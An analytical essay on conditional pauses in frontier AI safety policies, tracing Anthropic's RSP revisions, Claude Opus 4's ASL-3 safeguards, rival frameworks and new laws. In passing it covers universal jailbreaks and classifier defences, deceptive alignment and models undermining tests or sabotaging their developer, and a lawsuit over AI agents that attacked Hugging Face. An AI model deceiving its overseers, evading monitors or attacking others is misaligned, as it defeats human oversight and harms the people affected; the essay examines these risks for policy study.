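An appendix gave more detail on security, based on a forthcoming report by RAND, an American research institute, on protecting model weights. Anthropic would store sensitive weights centrally and let staff access them through managed interfaces, without downloading them. It would keep an inventory of the software used in development, require cryptographic signatures on software before use, harden its hardware against attack and sweep its premises for intruders.

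Before release, Anthropic promised to repeat its test by expert attackers for each form of access it offered, including fine-tuning by customers and publication of the weights. It warned that a model might be unable to pass if customers could fine-tune it without supervision or download it, because they could then remove its safeguards. The other deployment measures were:

- Automated filters to detect attempts at catastrophic misuse, applied to staff as well as customers.
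- Records of what people asked the model and what it answered, kept for at least 30 days.
- Prompt repair of any newly found weakness that could enable a catastrophe, for example within half the time that the catastrophe would realistically take.
- Exchange of information with other laboratories about weaknesses and incidents.
- Less restricted access for a few vetted users, such as cancer researchers who needed biological abilities that might also be dangerous.

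Some of these requirements are easy to check, such as whether records are kept for 30 days. Others require judgement, such as whether a criminal gang is "unlikely" to steal the weights, and in 2023 Anthropic left that judgement to its own staff. Anthropic expected its ASL-3 commitments on security and testing to be "difficult, binding constraints" that might apply within a year or two.

### Planning for the cost of a pause

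Anthropic also promised to manage its plans and finances so that it could afford a pause in training, or a long delay between training a model and releasing it. During a pause, it would work on the missing safeguards while its partners kept their access to existing models. This would have made a pause much easier to sustain, since the company could have kept selling models it had already tested. However, its next model would have been delayed while competitors moved ahead.

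A promise of this kind is useful because a company that runs out of money after three months cannot sustain a six-month pause. But Anthropic did not name a sum to hold in reserve or a length of pause that it could survive, so outsiders could not check whether it was prepared. It did commit to documenting and testing its internal procedure for a pause. A staff member called the Responsible Scaling Officer would report to the board each quarter on how well the company was carrying out the policy.

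Version 2.0 does not repeat the promise about finances. Anthropic instead promised to develop procedures for pausing, run exercises to practise them, and "set expectations with internal stakeholders about the potential for such pauses". Exercises may be more useful than a vague financial promise when a pause is needed, but they do less to protect it from investors and creditors, who would be among the people most eager to end a long pause.

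### How version 2.0 changed the trigger

Version 2.0 took effect on 15 October 2024. It named "Capability Thresholds", each with its own "Required Safeguards", and used ASL only for sets of safeguards, no longer for models. The thresholds covered help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and the ability to automate or dramatically speed up AI research.

Anthropic later turned its exact 2023 autonomy test into a "checkpoint". Reaching it would prompt closer study and faster work on safeguards, but would no longer automatically require ASL-3. Anthropic explained that it had set the original trigger while still working out what the threats were, and now believed that autonomy at that level didn't justify ASL-3 safeguards. This may be a sensible correction, but it also shows a company removing a trigger as models improve, based only on its own judgement.

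For the remaining thresholds, version 2.0 required staff to make an affirmative case that a model was far enough below each threshold, rather than wait for it to pass a test written in advance. If they could not, Anthropic would "act as though the model has surpassed the Capability Threshold", which required stronger safeguards. This partly answers the complaint that a developer may continue until someone proves danger.

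In 2023 the tests were part of the policy, so the board had to approve changes to them. On branch 2a, this prevented Anthropic from quietly replacing an inconvenient test. Anthropic found that its best tests changed too often for board approval to be practical, and version 2.0 removed both the branch and the board check. Staff now chose the tests, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether the case was good enough. They had to inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust before a release, but did not need the consent of either.

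Anthropic also dropped the 6x buffer because the science was not mature enough to determine how large it should be. It replaced the buffer with informal forecasts of how much further training and better elicitation would improve a model's results. Anthropic kept the fourfold interval but extended the three-month interval to six months, because it had found that frequent deadlines left its teams too little time for thorough tests.

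In a footnote to version 2.0, Anthropic informally estimates that improvements made after initial training are worth a 3x rise in effective compute each year. At that rate, a model that gained almost 4x from larger training runs between tests would advance by about 5.3x in total if the tests were three months apart. With the longer interval of six months, it would advance by about 6.9x, which is more than the old buffer. The estimate is rough, and few models would hit this worst case. But better tests have to compensate for the extra time between them, and Anthropic had no measured buffer to show that they would.

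### How version 2.0 changed the pause

In version 1.0, a warning without safeguards meant a pause in training. In version 2.0, the first response was to "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels". Anthropic had three means of doing so, which it would use as follows:

1. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer could approve interim measures that gave the same assurance as ASL-3 but were faster or simpler to install. A product might refuse more answers or switch to a weaker model on certain subjects, and staff might move the weights to an isolated network.
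2. If interim measures were not enough, Anthropic would withdraw the model from use until it met the deployment standard, or delete the weights if it could not secure them. It expected this to happen rarely.
3. Meanwhile it would not train any model as capable as the one that needed ASL-3 security, or more capable. If a model in training reached that level, Anthropic would pause the run until the full ASL-3 Security Standard was in place and it had established that the standard was sufficient for the new model.

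The third of these provisions kept the pause. On a plain reading, interim measures could not end it, because Anthropic had to implement the actual standard. The provision's footnote confirmed that security alone was enough to continue training, even if the deployment safeguards were not ready. This had been implicit in branch 2b of version 1.0.

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund of GovAI, a research centre on AI policy, later described the policy that preceded version 3.0 as a commitment to pause development and deployment if Anthropic could not implement the required safeguards before the next level. This is a fair summary for training but a little too strong for deployment, because version 2.0 allowed a model that lacked the full safeguards to remain on sale with interim ones.

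The standard for resuming also became less specific. The security standard now required that Anthropic be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights", and the deployment standard required that its product be robust to persistent misuse. Experts still had to attack the product, but Anthropic no longer committed to a number of hours. The 30-day minimum for keeping records became "any necessary retention". Additions included independent testing of security and an expectation that security would occupy 5 to 10% of employees. Anthropic wanted the freedom to adapt its methods as it learned more. A fixed list of measures does go out of date, but outsiders can check it more easily than they can check an outcome.

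### Version 2.1 and the missing definition of ASL-4

Version 2.1, which took effect on 31 March 2025, did not change the wording of the pause. Anthropic added a higher weapons threshold, for models that could substantially help a state's weapons programme, and split its threshold for AI research in two.

The split lowered expectations for security. Version 2.0 required at least ASL-3 security for a model that could do the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, and the company expected to require stronger security that could stop attacks by states. Version 2.1 required only ASL-3 security for such a model, along with an affirmative case that Anthropic had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing its own goals. Only a model that dramatically accelerated AI progress would need ASL-4 security. Anthropic did not break a promise, because it had only said that it expected to require stronger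 security, but that expectation had been public for five months.

In the same update, Anthropic withdrew its promise to define ASL-4 before training an ASL-3 model. It would instead reconsider all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. Anthropic explained in its changelog that dangerous abilities "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels", so the old promise would have added needless complexity.

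The change became controversial seven weeks later, when Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* accused the company of releasing Claude Opus 4 without meeting a requirement it had promised to meet. The journalist later added a clarification and a further response from Anthropic. The company's page of past versions did not highlight the change, but it linked to a marked-up copy of the policy that discussed the change.

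Readers could reasonably disagree about whether Anthropic had broken its word. A commenter under the forum copy of *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* pointed out that the company had never determined that Opus 4 was over the ASL-3 threshold, and asked whether it had technically broken any commitment. Anthropic had also changed the policy before releasing the model. Version 2.1 did define capability thresholds above ASL-3, but it still lacked a description of the ASL-4 safeguards, which Anthropic planned to add in a future update. It is therefore hard to argue that Anthropic broke a commitment, but easier to argue that it backpedalled, because it had made the promise to reassure people about this very situation and withdrew it as the situation approached.

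### Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3

Anthropic had anticipated that a model might reach the weapons threshold. Its previous top model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was far enough below the threshold to remain under ASL-2, but had improved on some related tasks. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company then decided to apply ASL-3 safeguards to its next top model whether or not that model needed them. It wanted the safeguards working before they became compulsory, and it expected to need practice with them.

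Claude Opus 4 did clearly better than its predecessor on proxy tests for weapons work, including tasks about acquiring viruses. Some outside testers reported that it was qualitatively different from any model they had tried. The threshold was the ability to significantly help people with only basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make or obtain such weapons and use them. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 could do this but could not rule it out, and noted that testing takes longer as models approach a threshold. It did conclude that the model did not need ASL-4 safeguards.

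On 22 May 2025 Anthropic activated ASL-3 for Claude Opus 4 and said it might return to ASL-2 if further study showed that ASL-2 was enough. Anthropic kept the less capable Claude Sonnet 4 under ASL-2, according to the two models' joint system card.

Anthropic called its decision to apply ASL-3 to Opus 4 precautionary. It wrote in *Activating ASL3 Protections* that its policy allowed it to deploy a model "under a higher standard than we are sure is needed". The early decision to prepare was voluntary, but since version 2.0 the policy had required Anthropic to treat a model as over the threshold unless it could show otherwise. Given its results for Opus 4, Anthropic could either apply ASL-3 or hold the model back for more testing.

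The trigger worked roughly as Anthropic had written it. Doubt about the model led to stronger safeguards without anyone having to prove danger first. The pause remained untested. The case resembles branch 1 of the 2023 procedure, in which the next level's safeguards are ready and the company activates them and continues.

### The safeguards and the evidence for them

The main deployment safeguard was a set of "constitutional classifiers", separate language models that check users' prompts and Claude's answers and block harmful exchanges as they happen. Anthropic wrote descriptions of prohibited uses, clearly acceptable uses, and acceptable uses that came close to its threat models. It then generated artificial examples of each and trained the classifiers to tell them apart.

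The classifiers were meant to stop universal jailbreaks, ways of phrasing requests that reliably get past a model's safeguards. Anthropic worried most about those that extract detailed and accurate answers to most questions in a field. It was not trying to block single facts, such as the formula for a known nerve agent. Biosecurity experts had told the company that AI could contribute mostly through long processes, in which an attacker needs help many times and can fail at several points. An attacker would therefore need a jailbreak that kept working.

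Slower and more thorough monitors searched past conversations for attempts that the classifiers had missed. Outside firms watched public forums and black markets for jailbreaks, and Anthropic paid researchers through a bug bounty to report them. Anthropic planned to respond to each new jailbreak it learned of by generating many variations and retraining the classifiers on them within days or weeks. Vetted organisations with a legitimate need could get exemptions from some of the blocking.

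Anthropic supported its claim to have met the standard with its own adversarial tests and a bug bounty on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which it ran with the security company HackerOne before the release. Both showed that the classifiers made jailbreaks harder to find. They also revealed a small number of potentially effective jailbreaks, and Anthropic said it had found remedies for them. It acknowledged that its first implementation "will almost certainly not be perfect".

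The standard required only that realistic attackers be highly unlikely to get dangerous help consistently, so Anthropic could still meet it despite a few jailbreaks. If building a weapon takes months of assistance, a weakness that lasts two weeks may not be very useful. But Anthropic said it was still uncertain how long an attacker would need. At first, the classifiers covered only biological weapons, while the threshold also included chemical, radiological and nuclear ones. The evidence showed a real improvement over ASL-2, but it was harder to say whether the remaining risk was acceptable. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer made that decision.

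Anthropic reported that two people had to authorise sensitive access, and that it controlled changes to its systems and the software on employees' computers. It also limited how fast data could leave the systems that held the weights, to stop a thief from taking the whole model (Crouse (2025), in *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules*). Weights are very large files, so slow transfers give defenders time to notice a theft.

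Much of this followed a plan that Anthropic had published in October 2024, which included layered classifiers, a rapid response to jailbreaks, authorisation by several people and checks on employees' software. Anthropic labelled the plan non-binding, but it is decent evidence that the company prepared early and did not just relabel what it had in May. The standard for deployment safeguards had also stayed the same since October, although the security standard had changed.

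### The change to the security standard

Version 2.2 took effect on 14 May 2025, eight days before the announcement. It changed a footnote about insiders, meaning employees who might steal the weights or help someone else to. Previously, the ASL-3 standard excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The new footnote excluded every insider working for a state and every "sophisticated" insider. Anthropic defined a sophisticated insider as one who has standing access to systems that process model weights or can request temporary access. The standard still covered employees without such access.

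In *Ryan Greenblatt's Quick takes* (2025), the Redwood Research researcher accused Anthropic of weakening its security requirements at the last minute so that it could meet them. Anthropic had described the revision as minor, but Greenblatt was not sure that it was, because the company had not explained what "systems that process model weights" meant or how many people could get access to them. He guessed that a high proportion of technical staff might be able to. If so, he doubted that Anthropic could be highly protected even against criminals, since hackers commonly break into an employee's account and use that person's access. He also thought employees would find it harder to judge the company's security, because they could no longer do so by asking how easily they could steal the weights themselves.

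Anthropic had given its reasons in the changelog. For weapons, it mainly worried that many people would use a model without safeguards, which it thought was more likely to result from a universal jailbreak than from theft. It did not think the few employees who might be able to steal the weights changed that risk much. For models that could automate research, it mainly worried that AI systems would sabotage the company from within, which does not require theft.

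The argument about weapons has some force, and Greenblatt had some sympathy with the view that security mattered less at this threshold. But one thief can publish a stolen model, and many people could then use it without safeguards. In 2023 Anthropic had justified ASL-3 containment largely by the danger that a malicious actor would steal a model and use it as a weapon. Greenblatt added that as models become more valuable, people will have more reason to steal them, whatever their purpose.

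Greenblatt had the stronger argument on automated research. A model able to replace an entry-level researcher could speed up the AI work of whoever stole it, including people much less careful than Anthropic. ASL-3 security would also have to suffice for every model up to the next threshold, which version 2.1 set at a dramatic acceleration of AI progress. He suggested that the lower research threshold should probably require ASL-4 security from the start.

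Greenblatt also worried that Anthropic might already have breached its policy. The company needed ASL-3 security as soon as it could not rule out that Opus 4 had reached the threshold. If that happened before 14 May, while its security met only the new standard, Anthropic would have been out of compliance until the policy changed. Greenblatt recognised that there could be innocent explanations. Anthropic might have used temporary measures that met the old standard but were too burdensome to keep, or a late security review might have revealed a problem that Anthropic contained while it revised the policy. It might also have made its decision about Opus 4 only after 14 May, though he thought that would leave suspiciously little time before the release. The changelog explains why Anthropic thought the new standard was adequate, but not why it changed the standard that week.

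Greenblatt did not think much was at stake with Opus 4 itself. He did not consider slightly weaker security for a while a big problem, praised Anthropic for publishing its changes, and thought most other companies had worse policies. He believed OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro were about as likely to be over the same threshold, with much weaker safeguards. He was troubled that outsiders had to trust that Anthropic was complying with its policy, and would have to do the same with far more dangerous models unless someone independent could inspect the company's security.

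## What other developers and governments promised

In May 2024, sixteen companies agreed at a summit in Seoul not to build or release a model if they could not keep its risks within limits. The list in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) includes OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, Anthropic, xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu.ai. More companies had joined by February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

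Each company promised to publish a framework naming the risks it would consider "intolerable" and explaining how it would avoid them. In the most extreme circumstances, if safeguards could not keep the risks below its thresholds, the company would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all", in the words of a British government statement quoted in The Star's *16 top AI firms make new safety commitments at Seoul summit* (2024). The companies had to publish details before the next summit, in France in early 2025 (Freshfields' *Seoul summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*).

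The Seoul promise is a conditional pause that a company may end once the remaining risk is below the threshold. But each company set its own thresholds and judged for itself whether the risk was below them. No government had to approve either decision, and the commitments included no penalty for breaking them.

Many companies published safety frameworks. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares twelve of them and treats promises to halt deployment separately from promises to halt development. A company that only withholds a model from customers can still train a stronger one. Some companies make a weaker promise, in which a halt is one of several responses they might choose.

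OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta illustrate all three kinds. OpenAI published its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* in December 2023 and replaced it with the *Preparedness Framework* in April 2025. Google DeepMind's *Frontier safety* page lists four versions of its Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024 to April 2026. Meta published its Frontier AI Framework in February 2025. The main legal texts are the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act.

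| Text | Trigger | What must stop | What lets work resume | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | Safeguards cannot keep risk below the company's threshold | Development or deployment | Risk below the threshold | The company |
| OpenAI, 2023 | Risk still "high" after safeguards | Deployment | Safeguards that lower the risk to "medium" | OpenAI's leaders; the board could overrule them |
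| OpenAI, 2023 | Risk still "critical" after safeguards | Further development | Safeguards that lower the risk to "high" | The same |
| OpenAI, 2025 | High capability | Deployment | Safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk | OpenAI's leaders, on the advice of an internal group |
| OpenAI, 2025 | Critical capability | Further development | A written standard for Critical safeguards, and safeguards sufficient for development | The same |
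| Google DeepMind, 2024 | A warning before safeguards are ready | Deployment or development, unless the company takes other measures | Safeguards, or other measures such as better tests | Google DeepMind |
| Meta, 2025 | The model significantly helps towards a catastrophe | Release | Safeguards that lower the risk to "moderate" | Senior Meta staff |
| Meta, 2025 | The model uniquely enables a catastrophic scenario | Development | Safeguards, or a finding that other barriers would prevent the catastrophe | Senior Meta staff |
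| EU Code, 2025 | Risk not acceptable by the developer's own criteria | Development, release or use | A finding that the risk is acceptable | The developer, under EU supervision |
| SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act | None in the law | Only what the developer's own framework stops | Only what that framework provides | The developer; the state can enforce the framework |

Every company text in the table has some criterion for resuming, and so does the EU Code, but in nearly every case the criterion is the developer's own finding that the risk has become low enough. None lists measures in as much detail as Anthropic did for ASL-3 in 2023.

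### OpenAI's rule for the Critical level

OpenAI's 2025 framework covers three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has two thresholds, High and Critical. A High model significantly increases the risk of severe harm through existing routes, while a Critical model creates a new kind of threat. OpenAI defines severe harm on much the same scale as Anthropic defines catastrophe. In biology, for example, a High model could help a novice make a known weapon, while a Critical model could help an expert develop a new and highly dangerous weapon.

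OpenAI can, if it has adequate security, develop a High model before the deployment safeguards are in place, but it cannot release the model until they are. For a Critical model, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has "specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard".

The sensible reading is that OpenAI must write a standard for safeguards and then meet it before ending the halt, because the framework elsewhere requires safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risks of a Critical model during its development. Taken literally, though, the word "specified" would allow OpenAI to end the halt by writing the standard, even if it had built no safeguards. OpenAI had not written the standard in April 2025. The critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* noted that the responses to Critical thresholds were "not yet specified". OpenAI expected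 to update the framework before any of its models reached that level. Anthropic had made a similar promise about ASL-4 and had withdrawn it two weeks earlier.

Under the 2023 version, OpenAI scored a model's risk after safeguards and could continue developing it only if the score was "high" or lower. The commentary *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* summarizes "Critical" on the old scale as "do not train further", and ideally return to an earlier checkpoint or, if necessary, delete the model. An advantage of the old rule was that the same score determined when a halt started and ended. The new rule's trigger is easier to understand because it separates what a model can do from how well OpenAI contains it, but the end of the halt is less definite.

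A rule about halting development also needs tests during development. Under its 2025 framework, OpenAI tests every covered model before deployment. It tests a model earlier only if its forecasts and threat models suggest a severe risk during development, and it chooses which checkpoint to test. Anthropic's 2023 policy required a test after every fourfold rise in effective compute. OpenAI's approach could work if its forecasts are good, but if a model improves unexpectedly, OpenAI may not discover until training is over that it should have halted.

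The threshold for self-improvement also has a timing problem. A model reaches the Critical level if it is a "superhuman research-scientist agent", though OpenAI did not publish a detailed test for this. It also reaches that level if it produces a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and sustains that pace for several months. If "several" means three, OpenAI would have made about fifteen months of progress at the 2024 rate before this second trigger required a halt. OpenAI calls this trigger a lagging indicator, and it is hard to see how it could prevent the acceleration that the threshold is about.

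OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes recommendations. OpenAI's leaders can reject them, and a board committee oversees those decisions. The group must try to recommend actions that are "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk. This instruction is reasonable for most safety decisions, but it favours partial restrictions over the full halt that the Critical rule appears to require. In August 2026, when OpenAI could not rule out that its forthcoming model Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, it paused only the internal activities that did not meet its new security requirements (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). The framework also lets OpenAI adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without matching safeguards.

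Less than two weeks later, OpenAI wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it needed a broader approach than the existing framework and would revise it. Its later statements move towards requiring evidence of safety before each step. In September, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model learns from rewards. The company was still writing the framework to put this into practice, and it regarded full safety cases, like those used in aviation and nuclear power, as an aspiration.

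By November, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company was requiring a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, and another before release. If OpenAI applies this requirement strictly, it puts the burden of proof on the developer, as critics of RSPs had wanted. But OpenAI still reviews its own models, and it wrote only that its Safety Advisory Group "may" review the decisions.

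Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, then proposed a similar rule for the whole industry. Developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each in a series of capability thresholds, and the first threshold would prioritize whether people can still monitor what a model is doing. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* reports that they suggested measuring capability partly by perplexity, which is how badly a model predicts text. Common thresholds would make it harder for a company to choose a trigger that it expects never to reach. The proposal does not yet commit any developer to stop.

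### Google DeepMind and Meta

Google DeepMind organises its framework around Critical Capability Levels, at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without safeguards. In the first version, from May 2024, the company said that if a model triggered a warning before the safeguards were ready, it would put deployment or development on hold or take other measures, such as developing more precise tests.

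Because of the second option, Google DeepMind promised only to consider stopping. Under Anthropic's 2023 policy, better tests could also end a pause, but training had to stop while staff wrote them. Google DeepMind could use better tests to avoid pausing. However, its stated aim was that no model should reach a critical level without adequate security, and a more precise test can serve that aim if the first warning came far too early.

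Version 2.0, of February 2025, was firmer about release. A model that had reached a critical level could become generally available only after a corporate governance body found the safety case adequate. This condition could block a release, but it sets out a procedure and leaves the standard to the people who carry it out. When Google DeepMind (2025) published version 3.0 in September 2025, it said its risk assessments would include "explicit determinations of risk acceptability".

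Version 3.1 added an earlier set of thresholds called Tracked Capability Levels. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* explains that these prompt a proportionate assessment and safeguards once a risk becomes significant, before a model reaches a critical level. The update also raised the security standard for misuse risks, adding protection against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers. Starting earlier makes it more likely that safeguards will be ready in time, but the new levels do not themselves require a halt.

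Meta's 2025 framework had the bluntest language of the three. If a model would significantly help someone towards a catastrophic outcome, Meta would not release it until safeguards had reduced the risk to moderate. If a model would uniquely enable someone to carry out one of the framework's catastrophic scenarios, and the risk could not be reduced, Meta would stop development. It would also restrict access to a small number of experts and protect the model as far as technically feasible and commercially practicable.

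The trigger for stopping was narrow, however, because "uniquely" excludes a model that offers an attacker only what other tools already provide. If a model might enable a scenario, Meta planned to pause development while it investigated whether other obstacles would still prevent the catastrophe. If it found that they would, it could resume without improving its safeguards. OpenAI says Meta's framework helped inform its own criteria for which risks to track, one of which is that the harm must not already be possible with older tools.

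### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for them to show that they comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused.

Under the safety chapter, a company may proceed with developing, releasing or using a model only if it finds the systemic risks acceptable. It must define its criteria in advance and leave a safety margin. If the risks are not acceptable, or soon will not be, the company must take appropriate measures, including withholding, restricting or recalling the model as necessary, adding safeguards, and then reassessing the risks.

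This is the closest that any of the three legal texts comes to a conditional pause, and it covers development as well as release. It also requires a new assessment before the company continues. Its main weakness is that the developer writes the criteria for acceptable risk, much as at Seoul, though here a regulator, the European Commission's AI Office, can examine those criteria and question the result. Since August 2026 the Commission has also been able to impose fines under the Act, and it can require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It has no comparable express power to stop a training run.

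California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, but sets no danger level at which a developer must pause. The framework must describe their thresholds for catastrophic risk, their safeguards, and how they review both when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively inside the company. A developer that breaks its framework can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

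SB 53 can turn a developer's promise to pause into a legal duty, but only while the promise remains in the developer's framework. The developer may change the framework as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A company can therefore avoid a breach by writing a vague promise from the start, or by weakening the promise when it foresees breaking it.

A developer's rule on halting will also be harder for California to enforce under SB 53 if the rule is in a voluntary policy but not in the document the developer publishes to comply with the Act. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how its practices align with California's law and the EU Code. The Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach and included internal practices that "go beyond current legal requirements". The new document's contents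 page lists safeguards, security, incident reporting and the process for changing the framework itself.

Older laws might fill part of this gap. In late 2026, California's attorney general sued OpenAI over an attack that its AI agents had carried out that July on Hugging Face, a platform for hosting AI models. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and nuisance laws and alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies" and misled the public about its safeguards. OpenAI may defeat these allegations, but if the state wins, a company could be liable for breaking a safety promise that no AI law required it to make. A court could also order changes to how OpenAI tests its models, in which case OpenAI would no longer decide alone when its safeguards were good enough.

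New York nearly went further than California. The RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, would have barred large developers from releasing a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The ban would have applied whatever the developer's own framework said, though it covered only release, not training. Amendments agreed with the governor removed the ban and brought the law close to California's, with duties to publish a framework, follow it and report serious incidents. The amended Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and does not itself require any developer to pause.

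## Whether safety research is what ends the pause

In 2023, supporters of RSPs expected a conditional pause to motivate developers to do safety research as well as hold back dangerous models. Anthropic (2023) wrote when announcing its policy that the scheme "directly incentivizes us to solve the necessary safety issues", because solving them would allow scaling to resume. METR wrote that an RSP commits a developer to making its protective measures succeed if it wants to go past a point that would otherwise be too dangerous.

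Both statements suggest that safety research is an exit condition, something without which the pause cannot end. The argument runs as follows:

1. A pause ends only when the developer's safeguards are sufficient for the capability that triggered it.
2. For some capabilities, sufficient safeguards do not exist yet, and building them requires new science.
3. So for those capabilities, the pause cannot end until safety research has produced that science.

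The conclusion follows from the premises if "safety research" means anyone's research. METR had in mind major advances in the basic science of AI safety and information security. A university or a competitor could make the discovery that ends a company's pause, even if the company's own researchers make no progress.

### Exits that need no new safeguards

The first premise nearly defines a conditional pause, but it describes actual policies less well. Under Anthropic's 2023 policy, a pause could end in several ways without better safeguards. Anthropic could find that its test had been too cautious, amend the policy with the board's approval, or loosen the rules in an extreme emergency caused by a reckless rival.

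A footnote described another way a pause could end. Anthropic defined its levels by how much risk a model added to a baseline, which could change. If defences against biological or cyber attacks improved, or if dangerous information became more widely available, a model that once needed ASL-3 safeguards might later need only ASL-2. Anthropic did not count other companies' language models towards wider availability, to avoid a "race to the bottom".

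METR allowed for a similar possibility with AI agents that can copy themselves and survive without human help. It thought society might one day be able to shut such agents down, perhaps by using many capable AI systems that keep each other in check. Using those systems this way would require high confidence that they were aligned.

A pause could end well even if nobody had learned anything new about AI, for example because the world had become much better at stopping pandemics. It would be harder to welcome a pause ending because weapons recipes had spread. The model would then add less risk than before only because the world had become more dangerous without it.

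Outside defences help least when the worry is that a model might deceive its own developer. The first premise is most plausible in that case, provided the developer doesn't rewrite its policy.

### Engineering and discovery

Some safeguards are engineering problems, meaning people know roughly what the finished work would look like and can estimate its cost. Others depend on a discovery, and nobody can say when or whether it will come. Only safeguards that depend on a discovery support the argument's second premise.

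METR's bioweapons example is mostly an engineering problem. Preventing misuse and theft is difficult, but companies already know how to filter requests, monitor users and harden networks. Anthropic expected its ASL-3 measures to take "intense research and engineering effort", and in May 2025 it announced that they were in place. So an engineering problem can include research, as long as a company can plan for that research.

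Anthropic was less confident about higher levels. It warned in the 2023 policy that these might require "research or technical breakthroughs" to produce affirmative evidence that a model was safe, which was generally impossible at the time. In its announcement, it gave the example of using interpretability, the study of what a model computes internally, to show that a model was unlikely to behave catastrophically in certain ways.

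Anthropic also published some early thoughts on ASL-4 safeguards so that it could start preparing. It stressed that they were guesses:

| Area | What Anthropic thought ASL-4 might require | What this would take |
|---|---|---|
| Security | Theft is prohibitively costly even for a state helped by many employees and by the model itself | Engineering, plus new security research and several years of planning |
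| Alignment | An affirmative case that the model will not try to undermine safety measures or cause a large catastrophe | Discoveries in interpretability, alignment training and evaluation |
| Evaluation | Tests that allow for many AIs working together, and for a model that could undermine the test | Probably discoveries |
| Monitoring | Automatic checks on all use, with alarms that shut the model down before it can do harm | Mostly engineering |
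| Verification | External audits of the other measures | Competent, independent auditors |

Anthropic predicted the new security research and the years of planning. The rest of the last column is a matter of judgement, but the alignment row is the clearest case of discovery. A model that shares its developer's aims and one that is pretending to may behave identically in every test. If the second is good enough at pretending, more testing of the same kind won't expose it.

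This reasoning only applies to models that are capable enough to deceive their developers. If a model is too weak to do that, its behaviour is decent evidence of its aims. Strong containment might also make it safe to use some models that nobody fully understands. The second premise is therefore plausible for very capable models but doubtful for weaker ones, and nobody knows exactly where the boundary lies. METR was right to write only that sufficient safeguards "might" require major scientific advances.

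By 2025, Anthropic sounded more confident that it could plan ahead. In version 2.2 of its policy, it listed capability thresholds with their required safeguards, and called the safeguards "achievable with sufficient investment and advance planning". But some of the thresholds would require ASL-4 standards, which Anthropic had not yet written, so it was hard to know whether those standards were achievable.

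### Hubinger's understanding-based evaluations

Evan Hubinger made the strongest version of the exit-condition argument in *RSPs are pauses done right*. He left the condition for models capable of takeover blank and wanted researchers to fill it in with "understanding-based" evaluations, which test whether people understand a model well enough to rule out dangerous hidden aims. His main worry was deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training because this helps it pursue a different goal later.

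In his account of how things could go well, governments make these evaluations compulsory. A developer whose model might be capable of takeover can keep scaling if it has made enough progress in interpretability to show that it understands the model. Otherwise it can't scale any further until someone solves interpretability, which forces it to move resources from scaling to interpretability research.

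For the plan to work, researchers must find a way to test whether they understand a model, and they must also understand it well enough to pass. Hubinger assumes that they will clearly have such a test by the time governments need to write the rule. If they don't, a paused developer will have no test to pass, and its researchers might not know if they had come to understand the model well enough.

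Hubinger was at least open about this. A developer that admits it doesn't know how to show that a model is safe has made clear that it must stop, whereas one with a weak test can pass it and continue. But leaving the test unspecified only works if everyone treats the gap as a barrier, and a company under pressure could just as easily treat it as permission to decide later.

He also assumed that safety requires interpretability. He wrote that he could feel good about humanity's chances only if people had powerful tools for seeing what models were doing during training. This is an expert's conviction, but he offered little argument that nothing else could work. Someone who expects ordinary alignment training to succeed could reasonably object that his rule might hold back safe and useful models for years.

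### From a research effort to a decision to resume

A pause can guarantee that a developer works on safety, but not that the work succeeds. Anthropic promised to use a pause to work on the missing safeguards, and Hubinger expected companies to move staff and computing power into interpretability. Doubling the number of researchers might halve the time to a solution, or make no difference if everyone is pursuing the wrong idea. METR's phrase about committing a developer "to succeed" can only mean that the developer promises to stay paused if the work fails.

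Even a real discovery would not be enough to end the pause. A method that explains how a small model works also has to work on the model that triggered the pause, which may be much larger. The developer then has to apply it to that model, and may find that the model does have dangerous aims. Someone also has to decide whether the evidence meets the standard for ending the pause.

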